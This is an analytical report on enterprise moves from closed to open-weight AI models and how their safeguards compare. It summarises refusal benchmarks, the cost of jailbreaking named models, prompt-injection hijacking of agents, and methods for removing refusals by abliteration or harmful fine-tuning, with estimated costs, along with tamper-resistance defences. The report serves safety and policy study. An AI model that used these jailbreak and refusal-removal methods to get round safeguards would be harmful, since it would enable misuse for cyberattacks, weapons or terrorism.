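Cost explains the changes in market share on Vercel much better than fear of the US government does. Customers who feared another shutdown should have left Anthropic first, but its share of tokens slipped only from 32% in June to 30% in July, while its share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. Google, whose models nobody had suspended, fell from 24% of tokens to under 11%. Total volume grew by 59% in July, so Google's own volume must have dropped by nearly 30%, which means that in this case work did leave a closed provider. Vercel attributes the change mostly to consumer products such as personal assistants, and to DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which costs a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token.

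Customers who switched over the summer might have been reacting to the shutdown, to the release of better models, or to both. GLM 5.2 became available on 16 June, four days after the shutdown, and its daily volume on Vercel grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July.

Fable 5's return is also hard to interpret. When access resumed on 1 July, its daily volume on Vercel went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had not used it before. That could mean that most of the original users had been scared off, or that many more teams had time to try the model, which was available for all of July but only four days in June. The original users could all have come back and still been a small minority.

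Usage data don't measure resilience well, because a company that keeps using Claude until something goes wrong generates hardly any tokens on its open-weight fallback. Procurement can also take longer than five months. The shutdown may therefore have prompted preparations that these figures don't show, but such preparations don't move much use away from a closed provider's safeguards until they are needed. A better test would compare American customers with foreign ones before and after the order, since foreign customers had more reason to worry.

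Companies and analysts most often cite cost as the reason use has moved to open-weight models, and cost was also prominent in the surveys of motives. Thomson Reuters's technology chief said that specialising an open model gives good results at lower cost. PwC's Likens attributed his clients' interest to the steep rise in their token use. The usage data give little reason to think that companies switched for resilience.

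### How much is self-hosted

All the token figures above cover models that someone else hosts for the customer. Self-hosted use leaves much less evidence, and every available measure of it also counts something else.

Download counts are not a reliable measure of how much open-weight models are used or self-hosted. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of models from American, Chinese and European developers by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. But Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. If a company fetches a model once, copies it to a hundred servers and uses it for two years, that counts as one download. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year. Some downloads are also by inference providers, which host the models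 for others.

The number of downloads greatly exaggerates how many people run something comparable to ChatGPT at home, because most downloads are of small models. Around three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (another name for weights). Models of that size can run on a good personal computer. Across Hugging Face, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Many of the smallest models only sort or label text, and Lambert and Brand left models of that kind out of their count.

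OpenRouter's data are also most likely to miss self-hosting when the models are small. A Hacker News commenter on the 100-trillion-token study made this point, saying that people may be using more small models than before, but on their own machines. Downloads of versions repackaged for personal computers would measure this more closely. Lambert and Brand exclude these repackaged files when they count modified models, because there are so many copies of the popular ones.

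Data on server software has a similar problem to download data. Menlo uses activity around vLLM, a free program for running models, as a sign of what startups and independent developers adopt. But both organisations that self-host and companies that sell inference use vLLM, and an installation count alone would not distinguish them. Sales of AI chips are even less specific, because the same chip can run an open-weight or closed model, or train a new one.

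Organisations that self-host on limited hardware give up some capability. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. An organisation that wants to run the strongest open-weight models on its own premises has to buy and maintain a good deal of equipment, which it can avoid by renting the same models from an inference provider.

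Among the 1,411 developers who answered Mozilla's question about obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security and compliance, and 23% the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling. Some of these problems largely disappear when an inference provider runs the model, which is why Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting. The growth of Fireworks and the rise in Ramp's figures are consistent with that hypothesis.

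Regulated industries are probably the main exceptions. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, told Kulp that finance and healthcare companies are especially interested in open models because they need to keep data on local systems. Their self-hosted use could be substantial without appearing in any of the token counts.

For companies as a whole, hosted use of open-weight models is probably larger than self-hosted use and growing faster, at least for the most capable models. The evidence does not support a percentage, and it is biased towards hosting because companies can count hosted use and like to advertise it.

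Customers who use hosted open-weight models often still depend on the model's developer. The open-weight tokens that Vercel counted in June and July all went to services run by the developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. Those customers now relied on a Chinese provider, and they would gain most of the independence that open weights offer only if they moved the same model elsewhere.

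## How well do safeguards work before anyone removes them?

An organisation that leaves a closed model loses only the protection that model provided. If the model would have told an employee how to make a poison, switching gives the employee no extra help. How much safety is lost therefore depends on how the safeguards of closed and open-weight models compare as released, before anyone alters the weights.

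Most published tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether asked plainly or with a jailbreak. Hardly any measure what a provider does after a suspicious request, such as reviewing or closing the account. The tests therefore make provider-hosted and self-hosted models look more alike than they are in practice, because a self-hosted model has no provider to take those steps.

### Plain requests for help with terrorism

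Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, an unusually large number. Four models were closed and 23 had open weights, and they ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to large flagships. The testers asked each question once, in English, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has catalogued. Some stated a wish to cause harm, some gave no purpose, and some were presented as research.

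The 27 models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. The testers judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a competent person could find through web searches. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources.

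The models refused most reliably on the best-known threats. They refused about 80% of requests involving explosives, but only about a third of those involving edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, which for a terrorist mostly means avoiding detection.

When the testers presented requests as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. Refusal training doesn't enable a model to verify that claim. A provider can ask for proof, as OpenAI does with security professionals, but providers so far make such checks for only a few uses, and nobody can make them for a model that someone runs on their own computer.

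Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models ranked lowest, along with two models that third parties had modified to remove their refusals. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed was "not the dividing line". On this evidence, a French ministry that switched from Claude to one of those Mistral models would lose a good deal of protection, but it would lose little by switching to Falcon3 instead.

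However, four models are too few to support a general conclusion about closed models. Tech Against Terrorism also scored the answers itself, and alarming results help its campaign for developers to test for terrorist misuse. Including the two altered models makes the averages look worse than they should. If every model was asked about the same number of questions, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

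The test's biggest limitation is that it ended with the model's first answer. Someone who asks Claude for bomb-making instructions leaves a record with Anthropic even if Claude refuses. With Falcon3 running on their own computer, they could keep rewording the request without leaving a record with any provider.

Other tests also show large differences among closed models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists Stanford University's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a perfectly safe model would score 1. The two highest-scoring models were closed, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.92. The other closed models did no better than some open-weight models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65, about the same as Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick at 0.66, and Grok-4 scored 0.40, below the open-weight DeepSeek R1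 at 0.47.

Consumer chatbots did worse when researchers asked them for help planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. Meta said it had since taken steps to fix the problem. The operator of a hosted service can apply such a fix for all its users at once.

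Part of the variation probably comes from what developers choose to test. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, compared the system cards that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic used extremism as a test scenario for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has nothing similar.

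### Government tests of open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has come closest to comparing models as users get them. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters, as many self-hosting organisations would. It tested Claude and GPT models with the safeguards the public gets.

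GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 obviously malicious cyberattack requests that CAISI wrote, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. According to CAISI, this is because the safeguards respond to overtly malicious wording, which these tasks didn't contain. This resembles the effect of the word "research" in the terrorism benchmark.

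GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether its answers were correct, so they could be less useful to an attacker than the gap with the American models suggests.

Two weeks later CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, so the institutes tested a hosted version, and the hosting arrangement limited them to a few tests. They found that the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, so a hosted model can evidently lack effective provider-side safeguards.

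K3 was considerably less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best models achieved it in about 20. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

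For these comparisons, the institutes switched off the American models' provider-side safeguards, which would have caused refusals, to measure the models' full ability. The results therefore do not show which model would help a member of the public more. An ordinary customer of a closed model might get less help with an attack than from K3, even though the closed model is better at it. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and AISI's blog lists no later evaluation of K3 up to 26 October 2026.

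AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar experience with two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, describing the testers' work as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly on tasks that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but the testers got past these refusals with little effort.

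An open-weight model can ship with strong refusals. In a 2025 evaluation published by NIST, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the four American models, which include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The American models complied with between 5% and 12% of the harmful requests, so open weights cannot explain the gap between DeepSeek and the American developers in that test.

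### When the user tries harder

Recent open-weight models are good at refusing plain requests but not at resisting jailbreaks, which is much harder. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for the research non-profit FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of cases against attackers with little skill. One of the successful attacks was already public and had worked on the previous version. Jailbreaking the model barely reduced its capabilities.

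The testers tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could have added filters there, but either it had none or they did not work. A customer who moves from that service to a self-hosted copy would lose hardly any protection against jailbreaks.

Moonshot's newest model has the same weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Moonshot had also removed cyber-related data from the model's training before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A jailbroken K3.1 Pro may therefore agree to help with a cyberattack but be less capable of it, and the compliance figures don't measure that capability.

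Differences between the tests may explain why refusal rates were nearly 100% in FAR.AI's tests but 57% in the terrorism benchmark. FAR.AI's testers used direct requests on two large, recent models. Tech Against Terrorism included older and smaller models, and many of its questions gave an innocent reason or no reason.

### How long closed models hold out

Expert testers have broken the safeguards of every leading closed model they have seriously attacked. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which Davies describes in *State of Jailbreaks* as attacks that work consistently over the many exchanges a harmful project needs, not tricks that produce one offensive answer. His team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers and has broken them every time.

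Jailbreaking has become more work, however. AISI reported in December 2025 that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. The think tank CNAS (2026) collected later results, including AISI's findings on Fable 5 as Anthropic reported them in the model's system card. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models and estimated how much money an attacker with its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

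| Model | Weights | Effort needed to defeat the safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | About 15 minutes | Struppek and colleagues |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Under $300 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Under six hours of expert work | CNAS |
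| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Hours of expert work for single exchanges, days for longer tasks by an AI agent | CNAS |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | No universal jailbreak found; probably over $14,000 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

The two results for Fable 5 are compatible because AISI's specialists attack safeguards for a living, while FAR.AI's prices are for a low-effort attacker who relies on automated tools. FAR.AI notes that an expert could find far more ways past the safeguards, and that passing its tests does not certify a model as secure. Automation may also reduce the need for expertise, since AISI announced a technique in February 2026 that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

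The six-hour figure may understate how well safeguards protect against criminals, because AISI's testers work with the developers' cooperation, while a criminal who spends six hours probing Claude may lose his account before he succeeds. If he does succeed, the provider can fix the weakness for everyone, as Anthropic did with the Amazon technique in June. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on existing copies indefinitely, as Struppek and colleagues point out.

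Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closer to V4-Pro than to Fable 5 in how easily their safeguards fail. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence, so the difference comes from what developers have chosen to build. Developers of closed models can build strong safeguards, but some have made little use of that opportunity.

Strong safeguards also block some honest users' work. Anthropic explains that it set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wider margin of requests around the harmful ones than it had for earlier models, knowing that this would stop more harmless work. A security researcher or biologist whom these filters repeatedly block has a good reason to try an open-weight model. Some legitimate users may therefore be most eager to leave the closed models with the strongest safeguards.

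Tests of safeguards are also falling behind the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, the hardest such network AISI has built. Both models solved it, but AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards and warns that the results do not apply to the versions the public uses. How well those safeguards hold matters more than it did for GPT-5.5, but these tests did not measure it.

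### What changes when a user moves

Moving from a good closed model to a good open-weight one changes little for a person who asks openly for something terrible and gives up when refused, because both models will nearly always refuse. Most employees who might misuse an employer's AI on impulse are presumably in this group. Someone prepared to spend an afternoon trying gains a lot by leaving Fable 5 but hardly anything by leaving Grok 4.5.

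The loss of protection is probably largest for cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders ask for much the same things, so trained refusals are a poor way to tell them apart, and the best closed providers rely on filters, identity checks and monitoring. GLM-5.2 and K3 did what they were asked. Open-weight models are less capable, though. AISI put the best of them four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, and CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind in general capability. A weaker model can still be attractive if it is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at list prices, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

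**Biological and chemical weapons.** A user who leaves an American closed model for GLM-5.2 will get answers to more sensitive biology questions without a jailbreak. Even a small difference matters because the possible harm is so severe, but the government tests did not establish whether the extra answers would help anyone make a weapon. For chemical weapons, the main evidence is the terrorism benchmark, where both open and closed models had large gaps in their safeguards.

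**Terrorism and other violence.** Refusals depend more on which model the user picks than on whether its weights are open. Switching from Claude to Falcon3 barely changes them, and switching from one of the weaker consumer chatbots might even improve them. But the user always escapes the provider's record of his requests, which matters most if he plans an attack over weeks.

Refusals have never done much to prevent fraud and influence campaigns, because a fraudulent invoice reads like a genuine one. The main protection lost when a user switches to provider-independent AI is account monitoring. None of these evaluations measured how often monitoring catches anyone, so the loss could be trivial or serious.

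An outsider can hijack an organisation's AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. GLM-5.2 did much better, and CAISI never hijacked it with publicly available attacks. When CAISI tailored the attacks to each model, it hijacked GLM-5.2 sooner than the American closed models. An organisation that moves its agents to an open-weight model takes on this risk even if all its staff are honest.

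## How cheaply can a downloaded model's refusals be removed?

In 2023, removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model cost under $200, and free software has since automated much of the work. Refusals in a model of that size stop only people who don't try to remove them. The modified model agrees to nearly every request, but it is dangerous only to the extent that its answers are useful.

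### Why refusals come off so easily

A model gets most of its knowledge from the first and longest stage of training. Developers usually teach it to refuse in a later stage, with much less data. This later training changes how the model responds to a dangerous question, but the knowledge needed to answer it mostly stays in the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) with multiple-choice questions on science relevant to biological weapons. Meta's Llama 3 models scored about the same before and after the team removed their refusals.

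Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety and separate from the weights that make it useful.

One way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The model learns to comply with harmful requests in general, including ones that weren't in the training examples.

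The other is abliteration, which suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that in 13 chat models this signal was largely a single pattern of activity. Strengthening the pattern made the models refuse, while suppressing it made them answer harmful requests and otherwise behave much as before. Abliteration edits the weights so the model can no longer produce the pattern. It takes less computing power than fine-tuning because it involves no further training.

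Researchers disagree about whether a single pattern explains all refusals. Some have found several patterns, and *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) found refusal spread across many layers of the largest models.

### How reliably removal works

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a standard test of tamper resistance and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It used nine attacks on each model. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of which used only harmless data, and the ninth interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran. Software tried 40 versions of each attack on each model, about 7,500 attempts in all, and kept the most damaging version from each set of 40.

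The harm score runs from 0 to 1. An AI grader scores the model's answers to harmful requests. Refusals score 0, and more specific and convincing answers score higher. The grader does not test whether the instructions would work.

An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that had answered 45% of the questions correctly still had to answer at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search would have favoured attacks that badly damage the model's abilities. When the team lifted it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of the questions correctly, down from 59%. A model this damaged may answer a request for help with a bomb, but the answer is unlikely to be much use.

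All 21 models failed the test, including five with added defences against tampering. Each model's worst score within the ability limit was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker did not have to choose the method carefully, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 across the models, close to the 0.84 average for the most damaging kind of fine-tuning.

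Some of these models had weak refusals to begin with, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before any attack. The scores also depend on the grader. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks with the main grader and 0.76 with a second one.

A bigger limitation is that all 21 models are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and few organisations would replace Claude or ChatGPT with one. Hossain and colleagues also ran early experiments on two larger models. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families under the same attack. One or two attacks on two models is weak evidence, but the results don't suggest that larger models are better protected.

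Refusals aren't consistently harder to remove from newer models either. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, using several kinds of abliteration and 972 harmful requests. The refusal rate left after editing ranged from 26 percentage points lower in the newer model to 37 points higher, depending on the pair and the method. One model refused more often after editing than before. But Young gave every method the same small number of attempts, and a determined attacker could keep trying. Young also ran the newest method only once per model, so the results for individual pairs could easily change.

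### What removal costs

The best-known prices date from 2023. Qi and colleagues used a paid fine-tuning service to remove a closed commercial model's safeguards for a few dollars. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on a single graphics card for under $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Both models were far weaker than today's, so we can't infer from these prices what it costs to remove a leading model's safeguards now.

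The cost has probably fallen since then for models of moderate size. Abliteration spread from 2024 onwards and, according to Young, can be done on one graphics card. Most malicious users don't have to do it themselves, because once one person has published a stripped model, others can download it for free.

The strongest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, and much less is known about them. Hadetskyi and colleagues at Cracken AI, a security firm, wanted a model for authorised hacking tests. They abliterated Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and tried to remove only its refusals about cybersecurity. In their own test, refusals of such requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused 75% of requests about violence and all requests for explicit content. On established public benchmarks, refusals of cybercrime requests fell less, from 88%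 to 51%. Other people had already published versions of Kimi K2 that refuse at most 20% of requests on any subject.

The model lost hardly any general ability. Hadetskyi and colleagues abliterated 24 models in total. On a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 2.8 percentage points, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. Two large models, Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, kept their refusals however strongly the team applied the method. The type of safety training and the model's design predicted to some extent which models would resist, but size did not. This resistance may matter little in practice, because the team used one fixed procedure for all 24 models and an attacker could adapt the procedure to a resistant model.

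The project used eight Nvidia H200 chips for a total of about 600 chip-hours across all the models. Hadetskyi and colleagues give no price, but the computing would have cost $1,200 to $6,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $10 per chip-hour. The skilled staff probably cost more than that.

At this scale, hardware is a bigger obstacle than removing the refusals. The team's server had 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need 1.5 terabytes, so an attacker would need at least two such servers to run it. Hardly anyone has that at home, but a criminal group with money could rent the servers and sell access to people who have no hardware.

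It is not publicly known whether K3.1 Pro's refusals can be removed as easily as K2's, and it may not matter much. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* describes a simple bypass that doesn't change the weights, and someone running the model on their own servers can use it too.

### Agreeing to help and being able to

The two models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were correct. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent may get the chemistry wrong, and a novice may not notice.

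Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure willingness and knowledge together. They took the share of dangerous requests that a model complied with, multiplied it by the share of related test questions that it answered correctly, and called the result "effective dangerous capabilities":

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

They define the safety gap as the difference between this number for the released model and for the same model without its safeguards.

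In biology, most of the released Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, so their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) were below 0.05 whatever their size. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy ranged from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, so at 95% compliance the small one would score 0.52 and the large one 0.81. The safety gap therefore widens as models grow, because removing a larger model's refusals exposes more knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. A developer who tests only the released versions would miss the widening gap, because those versions all look about equally safe.

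The measure is crude. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right. The questions are harmless, because publishing real weapons questions with correct answers would be dangerous. If models answer harmful questions less accurately than harmless ones, the product overstates the danger. The measure also doesn't test whether a person could carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

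Removing refusals can also damage the model. An AI judge typically rated the fine-tuned Llama models' answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals' answers, though the drop was smaller for larger models. This damage had not shown up in the multiple-choice scores. Abliteration left the quality of the answers almost unchanged, which gives an attacker one more reason to prefer it.

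Tests of practical tasks also show that removing refusals raises compliance more than competence. Young cites an experiment in which suppressing the refusal signal raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, coding models with their refusals removed agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but the smaller models' limited ability lowered their success rate.

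Abliteration can also change a model's judgement on harmless questions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions across 21,600 predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused, so any difference was a side effect. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their predictions were no more accurate. The same person made both abliterated versions, and the study did not test advice about crime. Still, someone who plans an attack or a fraud with an abliterated model may get more optimistic advice than the original model's.

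### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most attackers would stop once the model no longer refused, but a well-funded and skilled one could train it further for a particular kind of attack. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied how far such an attacker could get with the model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed that the attacker knew how to train AI models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

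The refusals were easy to remove. A round of extra training brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0% and left the model's general ability intact. The team then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially. One test had long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified one beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3, whose refusals had also been removed, on one of the four tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that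 studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and using a browser. An attacker with much less than a million dollars might therefore have achieved a good part of it.

In cybersecurity, this effort achieved almost nothing. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every version of the model and o3 scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach.

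OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the modified versions did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so by this account the release added little risk.

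The study is unusually thorough, but OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the methods under an agreement that let OpenAI approve what METR published. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones, but it has not disclosed which scores would count as "High". METR also notes that o3 had already beaten the experts' baseline on three of four biology tests, so a score below o3's is less reassuring than it sounds.

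The team used little training data and basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. But the team did not give rival open-weight models the same training, which probably exaggerated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than those models.

The finding about cybersecurity is the most out of date. In 2025, gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network without hints, even after OpenAI trained it with its own methods. In tests that NIST published in July 2026, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a 32-step simulated attack on average, with its safeguards in place and no special training by the testers. The networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, an attacker who downloads K3 starts with a model that is much better at hacking than the one OpenAI tried to create. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued, even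 small open-weight models might eventually reach "High" capability.

Removing the refusals from K3.1 Pro would not by itself bring back the hacking ability that Moonshot took out of it.

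## Can open weights be made to resist tampering?

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising of four ways to make open weights resist tampering. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability this way, by removing cyber-related data. The other three methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can train it against simulated attacks, make harmful fine-tuning slow, or try to remove the knowledge. Researchers have found cheap ways round all three. Filtering the data works better, but only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and the most detailed public test used models about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro.

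Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, using a small batch of examples. A defence is useful if removing it takes so many steps that most attackers give up.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then runs two loops, one inside the other:

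1. The inner loop plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. The software measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. The outer loop plays the defender. It adjusts the original weights in the direction that should make the attacked copy safer, while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.
4. Both loops repeat with other simulated attacks, for up to 750 rounds.

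In symbols, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still does well on harmless text. The defender chooses the two λs to set how much each term counts.

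The choice of L_TR was crucial. The team first tried to maximize the attacker's training error, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Making the attacked model's predictions about dangerous text as uncertain as possible worked better and hindered the attacker throughout the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and computing relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. TAR protected refusals much less well. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The biology defence also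 lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The team acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose both the fine-tuning method and the learning rate.

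Other researchers have been much less impressed with TAR. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparisons in *Deep Ignorance* because it was expensive and delicate to run. They cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. One of these, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), warns against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

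Every defended model that Hossain and colleagues tested failed. For TAR, they used the weights its developers had published. TAR lowered the worst harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before an attack, the defended model scored about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the undefended model, and few people would choose a model that had lost so much ability. Eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

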